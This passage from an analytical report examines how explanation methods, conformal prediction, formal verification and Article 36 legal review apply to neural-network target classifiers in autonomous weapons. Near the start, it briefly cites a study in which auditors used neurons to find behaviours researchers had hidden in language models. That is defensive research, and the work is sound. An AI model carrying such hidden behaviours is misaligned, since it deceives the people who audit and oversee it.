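Most of these studies concern language models. Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 is the closest to a military vehicle classifier, and its results are encouraging because a weapon's developer could probably make similar design changes. But its neurons respond to parts of ordinary photographs, such as wheels and faces, which people recognise easily. Radar images consist of bright reflections that often look nothing like an object, so researchers may find it much harder to name what activates a neuron. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) proposes a recogniser that addresses this problem by expressing each classification as a weighted sum of physically meaningful components, based on how parts of the vehicle scatter the radar signal. A radar engineer could check those components, though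 an operator in the field might not understand them.

A robot's limited computing power may also make its network's neurons less specific. Cammarata reports that smaller versions of InceptionV1 remain readable but have broader neurons, such as one that responds to many kinds of car. A small network on a drone might likewise have one neuron for all canvas-covered trucks. People could easily interpret that neuron, but it would not distinguish an army truck from a relief truck.

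People may also understand each neuron without understanding how the neurons act in combination, a concern Nanda raises about AI systems in general. An auditor might reasonably accept one neuron for canvas and another for tents without realising that the two together are enough to take a relief truck over the firing threshold.

Mapping a network takes far longer than an engagement lasts. But the network computes its neurons' values anyway, so a robot could store the strongest ones for every shot, and investigators could analyse them later. Analysing neuron values could also help an army check a network it has bought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in language models. For detecting harmful text, however, neurons usually performed worse than classifiers trained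 on labelled examples, so choosing a more readable tool may mean accepting lower accuracy.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even an accurate explanation does little for an operator who draws the wrong conclusion from it. In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with the help of AI. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Some of the biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, yet the small improvement from showing them could easily have been chance.

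Other experiments found that explanations can make people trust a system too much. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

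DARPA's Explainable AI programme, the most relevant military research programme, ran from 2017 to 2021. It funded 11 teams to build systems that could explain their decisions, both for analysing data and for controlling autonomous machines. In a 2021 retrospective, its managers reported studies with more than 12,000 participants. People generally preferred systems that gave explanations. However, explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The managers found no single method that suited every user and purpose.

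The medical results suggest caution about that last benefit, because the clinicians also received explanations when the AI was wrong and gained very little from them. The tasks and explanations differed, so both findings may be true. An army would have to test its own operators on cases the classifier gets wrong, with as little time as they would have in combat, and not just ask whether they like the explanations. An operator with five seconds to stop the robot might see that the heat map is brightest over the truck's canvas and take this as confirmation that the truck is military.

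### A cause and a legal justification

With enough time, investigators could build a good causal explanation of the truck's label, showing that the canvas and the tents both raised the score and that the robot would have held fire without the tents. A military lawyer would need different information to justify the attack, such as whether enemy soldiers were using the truck to carry ammunition, what the attackers had done to verify this, and how many people they expected to find in the tents. To her, the tents should have been a reason to stop and check, even though they raised the robot's confidence.

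Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, argue that machines can provide acceptable justifications without revealing what caused their decisions. People often act on intuition and find reasons afterwards, and society can still judge whether those reasons meet moral and legal standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld suggest that separate software could likewise search for reasons that justify an opaque system's choice, or that a second neural network could produce them. They consider this more promising than explaining the first network's inner workings, though they think both are useful. Article 36, by contrast, proposes explicability of the inner workings themselves.

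The comparison with human intuition is more convincing for a legal judgement than for recognising a truck, because the software's justification would start from the label "military truck" without justifying it. If a soldier offered the same justification, investigators would ask how he knew that the truck was military. They would need a causal explanation to answer the same question about the robot. If that explanation showed that the label depended on the tents, the lawyer could reply that relief organisations use tents too, and that the attackers should have checked further.

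A better classifier might instead rely on an enemy unit's markings on the truck's door. The causal explanation would then support the label, but it still would not show how many refugees the attackers expected to kill, because the network that produced the label did not calculate that number.

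## Combining neural networks with explicit rules and checks

When engineers cannot get a usable explanation of a neural network's output, they can limit what depends on that output. They can pass the network's labels to written rules, let rules block its proposals, replace it with a model that people can read, or have it refer doubtful cases to a person. They can also try to prove mathematically that the network, or the rules around it, will never behave in certain ways.

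### Four designs

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network supplies facts and rules give the verdict | Sensor data for the network; its labels and a map for the rules | "Permit" or "refuse", with the rule responsible | A wrong label leads to a wrong verdict with a plausible reason |
| A network proposes strikes and rules can veto them | The situation for the network; its proposal for the rules | The proposed strike or none | No rule covers the harm, or the network never proposes a safer option |
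| Engineers distil a readable model from a network | The network's answers to many cases | A decision tree or list of rules | The model copies the network's mistakes and may differ from it in rare cases |
| The system abstains when uncertain | The network's scores and a set of labelled test cases | A label, or a referral to a person | The network is confidently wrong, or conditions have changed |

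Arkin's governor combines the first two designs, because its rules rely on a classifier's labels and can only block shots that the robot's controller proposes. A veto is most useful when it draws on information that the network did not produce. If the network labels an ambulance as a tank, a rule against firing at ambulances fails, but a rule against firing within 300 metres of a marked hospital still works because it uses a map and the positions of the robot and the target.

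Benzmüller and Lomfeld would also use their software to veto an opaque system's actions. The software searches for justifications in rules that regulators have encoded. They call the result an ethico-legal governor. Finding one justification is a weaker test than checking every prohibition, so their plan also includes compliance checks. They suggest that the network could learn from the software's reasons until the two largely agree. That might improve the network's proposals, but the network might also learn which strikes the rules fail to block, and the veto would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

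Engineers distil a readable model from a neural network by running the network on thousands of cases and training a decision tree to give the same answers. If the tree replaces the network, people can read the rules that the robot uses. If the network stays in use and the tree only describes it, the two can disagree. A tree that matches 97 of the network's 100 verdicts misdescribes the other three, which may be the unusual cases that investigators care about. Like other decision trees, distilled trees work better for ethical modules than for image classifiers.

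Engineers can also build a readable model from people's judgements. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' choices between pairs of actions. It scores each action on duties such as minimising harm, and its learned principle specifies which differences in score make one action preferable. For a care robot with eight duties and six possible actions, the principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. An ethicist could check that many, but a principle for battlefield use would probably need many more.

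In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues wrote that they knew of no working ethical reasoner that combined learned and rule-based parts. One option they suggested was to use fixed rules for decisions that could kill someone and learned preferences for less serious ones. An armed robot designed this way would use the fixed rules for every decision to fire at a person.

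### Abstention and conformal prediction

The certainty threshold in Arkin's governor is a simple form of abstention. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule is to withhold an answer whenever the highest class probability falls below a threshold. This is the best possible rule if the probabilities are right, but a neural network's scores are often badly calibrated.

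Conformal prediction avoids this problem by outputting a set of labels whose reliability doesn't depend on well-calibrated scores. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering it in the 1990s. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate, α, and the method guarantees that

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

provided that new cases resemble the ones used to set it up.

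Suppose α is 0.1 and engineers have a calibration set of 19 labelled vehicles that the network did not train on. For each vehicle, they calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the network's score for the correct class. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.60, the label set for a new vehicle includes every class with a strangeness of 0.60 or less, which means a network score of at least 0.40.

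| Carrier | Truck | Tractor | Label set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Carrier | Passes the label to the rules |
| 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.45 | Carrier, tractor | Abstains because the vehicle is ambiguous |
| 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | Empty | Abstains because the vehicle is unfamiliar |

If the new vehicle is like another draw from the calibration set, its strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, which gives the 90 per cent guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but more of the sets will then contain several labels.

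The 90 per cent is an average over all vehicles, including those on which the robot abstains, so it doesn't apply to the labels that the robot acts on. Suppose there are only two classes, and of 100 vehicles 60 receive one label and 40 receive both. A set with both labels is always right, so the ten or so expected errors all fall among the 60, giving an error rate of about 17 per cent. In general, with two classes and an overall error rate of exactly α, the rate for single labels is

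(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had calculated this rate incorrectly.

The guarantee may also fail for a whole class of objects. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) explains that the guarantee concerns average coverage, not coverage for any particular input. If 95 of 100 vehicles on a road are carriers and five are tractors, a method with 95 per cent coverage could label every tractor "carrier". *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports that researchers have proved it impossible, in general, to guarantee coverage for each individual vehicle without assumptions about the data.

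Engineers can, however, calibrate each class separately. With enough images of tractors, they could ensure that the label set includes "tractor" for at least 95 per cent of tractors, even if tractors are rare. A robot that held fire whenever the set included a civilian class would then wrongly clear at most 5 per cent of tractors for attack. This version seems the most useful for a weapon, but a weak classifier would include "tractor" in most sets, so the robot would seldom fire.

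### When the battlefield changes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the data having the same joint probability in any order. If the first 19 vehicles are seen in summer and the twentieth in a snowstorm, the order matters and the condition fails.

Suppose that in the snow only eight of the next 20 carriers get a score of 0.40 or more for the correct class. Coverage has fallen from 90 to 40 per cent, but the software still applies the old cutoff. If a set is empty, the robot holds fire and the error does little harm to civilians. But if snow hides a tractor's wheels and the network gives "carrier" a score of 0.93, the set contains only that wrong label and the robot acts on it. Performance can fall sharply in unfamiliar scenes, where Shaya's radar network misclassified most vehicles.

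An enemy can deliberately break the condition that conformal prediction's usual guarantee depends on. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* points out that this guarantee fails when someone selects new data in response to earlier results. An enemy does this when it watches which vehicles the robot spares and disguises its carriers to look like them.

A sudden rise in empty sets would be a useful warning, and a commander could withdraw the robot until engineers recalibrate it. But this warning would not appear if the network were confidently wrong. To recalibrate it, engineers also need correctly labelled examples from the new conditions, which someone has to collect during the fighting.

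Abstention also requires time to wait. The robot on the valley road can refer an ambiguous vehicle to an operator, but a ship's gun cannot do the same with a missile five seconds away. Designers must decide in advance what the robot does with an ambiguous case if jamming cuts the radio link and it cannot reach an operator.

### Proving that an answer will not change

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a precise requirement for every permitted input, including the ones nobody tested. The usual requirement for a classifier is local robustness, which means that no input within a distance ε of a given input x receives a different class:

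for every x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, then class(x′) = class(x)

For an image, this means that changing every pixel by up to ε cannot change the label.

A network with one output shows how such a proof works. Suppose it calculates 2 × warmth − speed − 0.5 and reports "vehicle" if the result is positive. A warmth of 0.8 and a speed of 0.3 give 0.8. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the worst case is a warmth of 0.7 and a speed of 0.4, which gives 0.5. This is still positive, so one calculation proves that the label stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If each input can change by up to 0.3, the verifier finds a counterexample, because a warmth of 0.5 and a speed of 0.6 give −0.1.

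Larger networks are much harder to verify because many neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron may output zero for some inputs in the permitted range and a positive number for others, and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to skip most of these combinations and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu's developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace using less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and receives five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The developers had previously run 1.5 million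 simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault between the tested cases.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. For another requirement, 35 networks had counterexamples, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. One proof took about 50 hours for a single network, and another attempt ran out of time.

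By 2026 the ACAS Xu networks had become a routine test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The table gives the best single tool's results on some of the competition's tasks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Counterexamples |
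|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Indoor objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying it. The best tool proved every case for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, while most tools struggled with vision transformers, which are far smaller. The second-best tool solved 123 of the 200 transformer cases. The traffic-sign result is more worrying for weapons. Those networks use very simple weights, which suit low-power computers such as a drone's. Two of the three were more than 95 per cent accurate on German signs, but no tool proved any of their cases, and the best one found counterexamples for most.

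The permitted changes are also small. The moving-camera task covers movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a vibrating drone would exceed constantly. Training a network to withstand larger changes reduces its accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255, classified 84 per cent of small photographs correctly, and verification confirmed 66 per cent as both correct and robust. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57 per cent correctly, and verification confirmed 35 per cent.

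Verification tools can make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect; the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that other software could check, and an army would be wise to ask for such proofs too.

### Why nobody can verify "this person is a civilian"

A verifier needs a requirement of the form "if the inputs are in this set, the output meets this condition". ACAS Xu suits this form because its inputs have a direct meaning. For example, "the other aircraft is close and directly ahead" can be written as a range of distances and a range of angles.

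An image classifier takes brightness values as input, 150,528 of them in the case of VGG-16. Nobody can write down ranges for these values that cover every picture of a civilian and no picture of a fighter. Anyone who could would already have a perfect classifier and not need the network. A picture is also often not enough to determine a person's legal status.

Local robustness avoids the difficulty because it requires only that a given picture's label stay the same when the picture changes slightly, so a wrong label can also be robust. If a network labels a farmer with a hoe "fighter", a verifier may prove that no slight change in brightness would correct the mistake. A network that labelled everyone "fighter" would be locally robust for every picture and any value of ε.

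Researchers have begun to use another network to generate richer sets of images for verification. One task in the 2026 competition uses a network that generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, so a verifier can check every image it could generate within a range of distances and surroundings. A similar generator might let engineers prove that a robot holds fire for every image of surrender the generator can produce. That would be a considerable advance on proofs that cover only pixel changes, but it would not cover a wounded man surrendering in a way the generator never learned.

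Verification is more promising for modules that receive a few meaningful numbers. Some of the competition's tasks concern monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls when a particular input rises. Engineers could require that a network's estimate of civilian harm never falls when more people enter the blast area. A proof of this would rule out reversals like Delphi's between saving 100 people and saving 101, but it would not show that the estimates are right.

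### Verified ethical reasoners

Explicit ethical reasoners are easier to verify than image classifiers because their inputs are already statements such as "this plan endangers people". The usual method is model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and reports any that breaks a requirement.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked the decisions of ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft. Another component labels each plan with the ethical principles it would violate, and ETHAN selects the least bad plan according to a ranked list of those principles. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reports that they checked every combination of available plans and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The check covers the ranking as well as the program, because a badly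 ordered ranking would lead to landings the designers did not want.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that can prevent people from coming to harm. The robot simulates the consequences of its possible actions, including where nearby people are likely to walk. The paper proves that the robot chooses an action it predicts will end with a person falling into a hole only if it predicts the same outcome for every other action.

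Both proofs cover only the reasoning, and would hold even if ETHAN's other component misclassified a road as a field. Dennis and Fisher propose a design that makes this division explicit. Several "evidential reasoners" each assess one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" weighs their reports using readable logic. Engineers can verify the arbiter and separately test the accuracy of each evidential reasoner.

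For a weapon, this would at least let reviewers see which part a proof covers. But Charisi and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, warn that opaque learned components are probably unsuitable for critical systems, even when used only in low-level parts. The warning seems too broad for a camera that helps a robot avoid trees, but it applies much more strongly to a component that labels people.

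Verification also cannot show that the principles are the right ones. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. An army could run the same test with military lawyers in place of ethicists, though it would cover only the dilemmas written for it.

### Neuro-symbolic proposals for military use

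Neuro-symbolic AI is the general name for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Hagos and Rawat, whose work the US Department of Defense funded, propose it for autonomous weapons, with networks for perception and learning and symbolic reasoning for higher-level decisions. They summarise the approach as

y = g(f(Σ wx + b), z)

where f(…) is the network's output, z is a rule or other symbolic information, and g combines them. They note that g can take many forms, and for a weapon this choice matters most. If g is a veto, a rule against attacking hospitals always wins. If g adds scores together, a strike with a network score of 0.9 might lose 0.3 for being near a hospital and still pass a threshold of 0.5. Both designs are neuro-symbolic and both contain a rule about hospitals.

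Most of the military uses that Hagos and Rawat describe are possibilities or planning aids. A NATO-related system generates and evaluates courses of action in a simulated battle. DARPA's earlier RAID programme was meant to help commanders predict enemy movements. DARPA's newer programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), aims to combine learning with symbolic reasoning in systems that people can trust. Hagos and Rawat described it in 2024 as still in its early stages. ANSR has also supported research on verification, including the 2026 competition.

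Hagos and Rawat say that combining neural networks with explicit rules can make decisions easier to interpret, but they warn that the combined systems can be complex and hard to understand. Both may be true of the same weapon, since people can read its rules without knowing why the network assigned the labels those rules rely on.

### Athena AI

Athena AI, an Australian military decision-support system, uses neural networks to look for people and objects that the law protects. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that identifies non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. It alerts an operator that a person or object cannot be targeted, and a human decides whether to attack.

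According to the paper, a former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human-factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The developers keep a list of ethical risks, with who must reduce each one and when. They can trace every network to its training data, settings and test results. The operator can see the network's confidence, the probability of blast damage and other inputs to the system's advice.

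These records would help reviewers and investigators. If the system missed a red cross on a roof, for example, investigators could check whether its training images had included one at that angle. The confidence the system displays is less informative, because Roberson and colleagues do not report how well it matches the system's accuracy.

They also give no error rates, although they describe the system as a way to identify protected people and objects "quickly and accurately". They do not report how often the classifier misses a surrender, how it performs in smoke or at night, or whether operators with the system make fewer unlawful attacks than operators without it. An independent evaluation of the system's performance with human operators was still under way. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and most of the other authors worked for the research centre that had helped to develop the system,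 so the paper is mainly the developers' account of their own method.

As with any surrender detector, missed detections are more dangerous than false alarms. If 40 protected people are in view and the classifier finds 90 per cent of them, the operator gets no alert for the other four. An operator who understands the system will treat those four as unchecked, but one under pressure may treat them as cleared. To find out which happens, evaluators would need to show operators footage in which the system misses protected people, and count how many of those people the operators approve as targets.

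## Legal review of a weapon before it is fielded

Before an army fields any of these designs, its lawyers may have to decide whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. If the weapon contains a neural network, the lawyers must judge its future behaviour largely from test results, often without a readable explanation of how the network produced them.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers must check the weapon against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds their state. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state must not field a weapon whose use would be unlawful in all circumstances, and must restrict the use of one that would be unlawful only in some.

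The duty to review a weapon begins when a state is only studying the idea. A light review is enough at that stage, but development calls for a more thorough one. A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. This matters a great deal for neural networks, because the buyer may plan to use the weapon in terrain where the seller never tested it.

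The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that reviewers of a missile system must consider its targeting sensor as well as its warhead. By the same reasoning, a review of the robot on the valley road would have to include its classifier and its ethical module, since both help determine what it fires at.

"Means of warfare" is a broader category that includes equipment with a direct effect on a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in this category. During the war in Gaza, Lavender marked people as suspected fighters and Gospel suggested buildings to attack. Human analysts checked the suggestions and officers made the final decisions, but Buchan thinks the systems still need a legal review because they inform targeting. Software that only helps a pilot navigate would not need one.

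Reviewers have to decide whether the weapon is lawful, but not whether it is ethical or worth its price. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Lawyers disagree about the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If reviewers had to test weapons directly against the clause, machines that choose human targets might fail. Buchan regards it only as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

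### Which states review their weapons

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher, because states usually keep their reviews secret. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the reviews are. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures.

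The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", meaning law that binds states through their general practice. It reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare more generally, so it might not review a separate decision-support system like Lavender. Israel calls legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it has not said that customary law requires them.

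The ICRC thinks that states outside the Protocol must also check their weapons to be sure they can comply with IHL. Buchan agrees that the Geneva Conventions' general duty to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL requires a review before fielding. However, he argues that Article 36 requires more, because states bound by it must start the review at the study stage and consider all their international obligations.

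US policy adds rules for autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the directive also treats explainability as a relevant factor. Since the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can revise it without the consent of other states. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, which fits poorly with a slow approval process.

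Australia published a guide to its legal reviews of weapons in April 2024. In passages that Buchan quotes, the guide allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to conditions on its use. It also extends the review of autonomous weapons to cover their whole life, including in service.

### Reviewing the robot on the valley road

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, but a review would sensibly begin with a description of the intended use that is precise enough for the reviewers to work out which tests they need. An example is "guarding valley roads for up to six hours, in summer, against armoured vehicles, with farm traffic present". A description such as "ground operations" is too vague to compare with any test.

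They would then examine the technical evidence, including where the classifier's training images came from, how often it mislabels each type of vehicle, and whether its confidence is calibrated near the firing threshold. The engineers need to have tested the same version of the network that the robot will carry. Records like Athena AI's would make the evidence much easier to examine.

Lawyers reviewing a system need to understand its training and tests well enough to judge them, though Buchan does not expect them to become engineers. The lawyers may have to consult the company that built the system. Since that company wants the sale, they would be wise to have someone else repeat its tests.

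Reviewers first check the weapon against specific prohibitions, such as the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, neither of which covers an ordinary anti-tank missile. They then apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to assess in advance because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. Reviewers can still ask whether the robot makes it harder for a commander to comply with these rules, for example because nobody can recall it if refugees appear on the road.

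In many cases the sensible result would be approval with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions. The valley robot might need conditions like these:

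| What the reviewers find | A condition they could attach |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the classifier in snow | Do not activate the robot when snow is lying or forecast |
| It often labels tractors with trailers as carriers | Do not use it during the harvest |
| It makes few errors within 1,200 metres but many beyond | Software blocks shots at longer range |
| It cannot recognise people sheltering beside a vehicle | An operator must watch the area and be able to stop the robot |

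A condition on the robot's use helps only if someone can apply it. A commander can check a weather forecast, but she cannot follow an instruction to avoid "unfamiliar conditions" unless she knows what is unfamiliar to the network. The robot's surroundings can also change after activation. If fog arrives, for example, the robot must detect it and stop, or someone must be able to switch the robot off.

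Buchan thinks technical experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to limit the system to defence, to stable environments or to use under constant, direct human control. Under the last condition, the valley robot could no longer choose and attack targets by itself. If no condition is adequate, the reviewers should refuse approval.

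### How many successful tests are enough

Buchan warns that a weapon's excellent record of distinguishing combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if there is no sound technical explanation for it. Reviewers can calculate how likely that is, if "luck" is meant in the ordinary sense.

Suppose the classifier has the same unknown chance p of failing in each trial, and that one trial's result does not affect another's. The chance of no failures in n trials is

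(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the failure rate at which such a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the classifier completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
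|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000. A weapon's true failure rate also has to be well below the bound for the weapon to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the weapon has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

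Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If a robot encounters 200 civilian vehicles on each patrol and wrongly attacks one in 10,000, it has about a 2 per cent chance of attacking one per patrol. Over 1,000 patrols, it would make about 20 wrongful attacks. International humanitarian law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so reviewers must decide whether this rate is compatible with the weapon's intended use.

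The calculation also requires independent trials. Thirty thousand video frames of one tractor on one afternoon are closer to a single trial. Liezenga and colleagues tested vehicle detectors on 3,316 frames from only 80 videos. If the videos rather than the frames are independent, even a perfect result would give an upper bound on the error rate of 3/80, or nearly 4 per cent. Counting every frame as a separate trial would give 0.09 per cent, which is far too optimistic.

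The trials must also represent the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. If snow occurs in 1 per cent of expected encounters and the tests match that share, only 300 of 30,000 trials will involve snow. The bound on the failure rate in snow is then 1 in 100, so a robot could meet the overall target of 1 in 10,000 and still fail in one of every hundred snowy encounters. An army that expects to fight through a winter needs many more trials in snow.

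Retesting can also undermine the result. Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and tests each on 30,000 new cases. The chance that at least one version passes with no failures is 64 per cent. If the engineers reuse the same cases after correcting each mistake, a perfect score may show only that they have fitted the network to the test. Reviewers should therefore keep some cases secret and ask how many earlier versions failed.

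Few armies could stage 30,000 encounters with real vehicles, so most trials would probably use recorded or simulated data. Simulated trials are useful evidence only to the extent that the classifier fails in the simulator where it would fail in reality. Ordinary trials, however many are run, do not show how the robot would perform against an enemy who studies it and chooses the input most likely to fool it.

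### Whether reliability is enough without an explanation

A large enough test can rule out chance as the reason for a network's high score. But the network may also rely on a clue that is present in the tests and absent on the battlefield. Shaya's radar network, which relied partly on the ground around the vehicles, did well in familiar scenes and badly in new ones. Testing it on another 30,000 images of familiar ground would have confirmed its high score there without revealing the problem.

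Explanation methods can help reviewers, mainly by showing which further tests to demand. If an explanation shows that a classifier relies on the ground around the vehicles, testers know to move the vehicles to different ground. Testers who happened to try new ground anyway would find the same fault without an explanation.

Wood thinks the case for explainability in military AI is often overstated. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, use little or no AI, and soldiers can use them responsibly if they know when the weapons will work. He argues that explanations of opaque AI mainly help the engineers who design and repair the weapons that use it. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation before it fires.

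An explanation may mislead even a person who is supervising the weapon. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map explaining why a picture of a dog might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as one explaining why it might show a transverse flute. A fuller explanation might expose such a fault, but an operator in combat may not have time to read it. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and neglect the training that operators need. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) likewise warns that a system with explanations can remain just as opaque in practice, although it also holds that opaque systems are always partly unpredictable.

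Wood extends his argument to the period before deployment. He says that reviewing explanations in advance cannot usefully check a weapon's reliability, because nobody knows exactly which scenes it will encounter. A list of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit what mattered.

This is less convincing than Wood's argument about operators. Reviewers could examine explanations for a few hundred test cases, notice that tents or bare soil keep raising the score for a military vehicle, and order new tests. They don't need an explanation for every future scene. Wood accepts that explanations help engineers find such faults during development, and reviewers at that stage look for the same faults.

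The ICRC says a reviewer must be able to anticipate how an autonomous weapon will operate, and the weapon must therefore be "understandable, predictable and explainable". This duty clearly requires predictability, but it requires explainability only if reviewers can't predict the weapon's behaviour well enough by other means. A network that distinguishes missiles from aircraft over open water may operate in a range of conditions narrow enough to test thoroughly. At the edge of a village, the combinations of people, vehicles and weather are far too numerous to test this way, so reviewers would need stronger evidence about what the network relies on. If they can't get it, a tighter limit on where the robot operates is a better answer than more successful tests.

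Reliability is also harder to establish than supporters of testing sometimes suggest. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects any single score because reliability depends on the task, the place and the people using the weapon. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, but a trained marine knows how to keep the sand out. A missile that homes in on radar signals may work as designed and still strike a civilian transmitter, in which case the fault lies with whoever used it near one.

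A weapon's approval should specify the training its operators need as well as the terrain where it may be used. But training can compensate for only some faults. An operator who knows that the robot confuses tractors with personnel carriers can refuse to send it out during the harvest, but can't correct the robot if it mislabels an unexpected tractor while working alone.

### Comparing networks with dogs and soldiers

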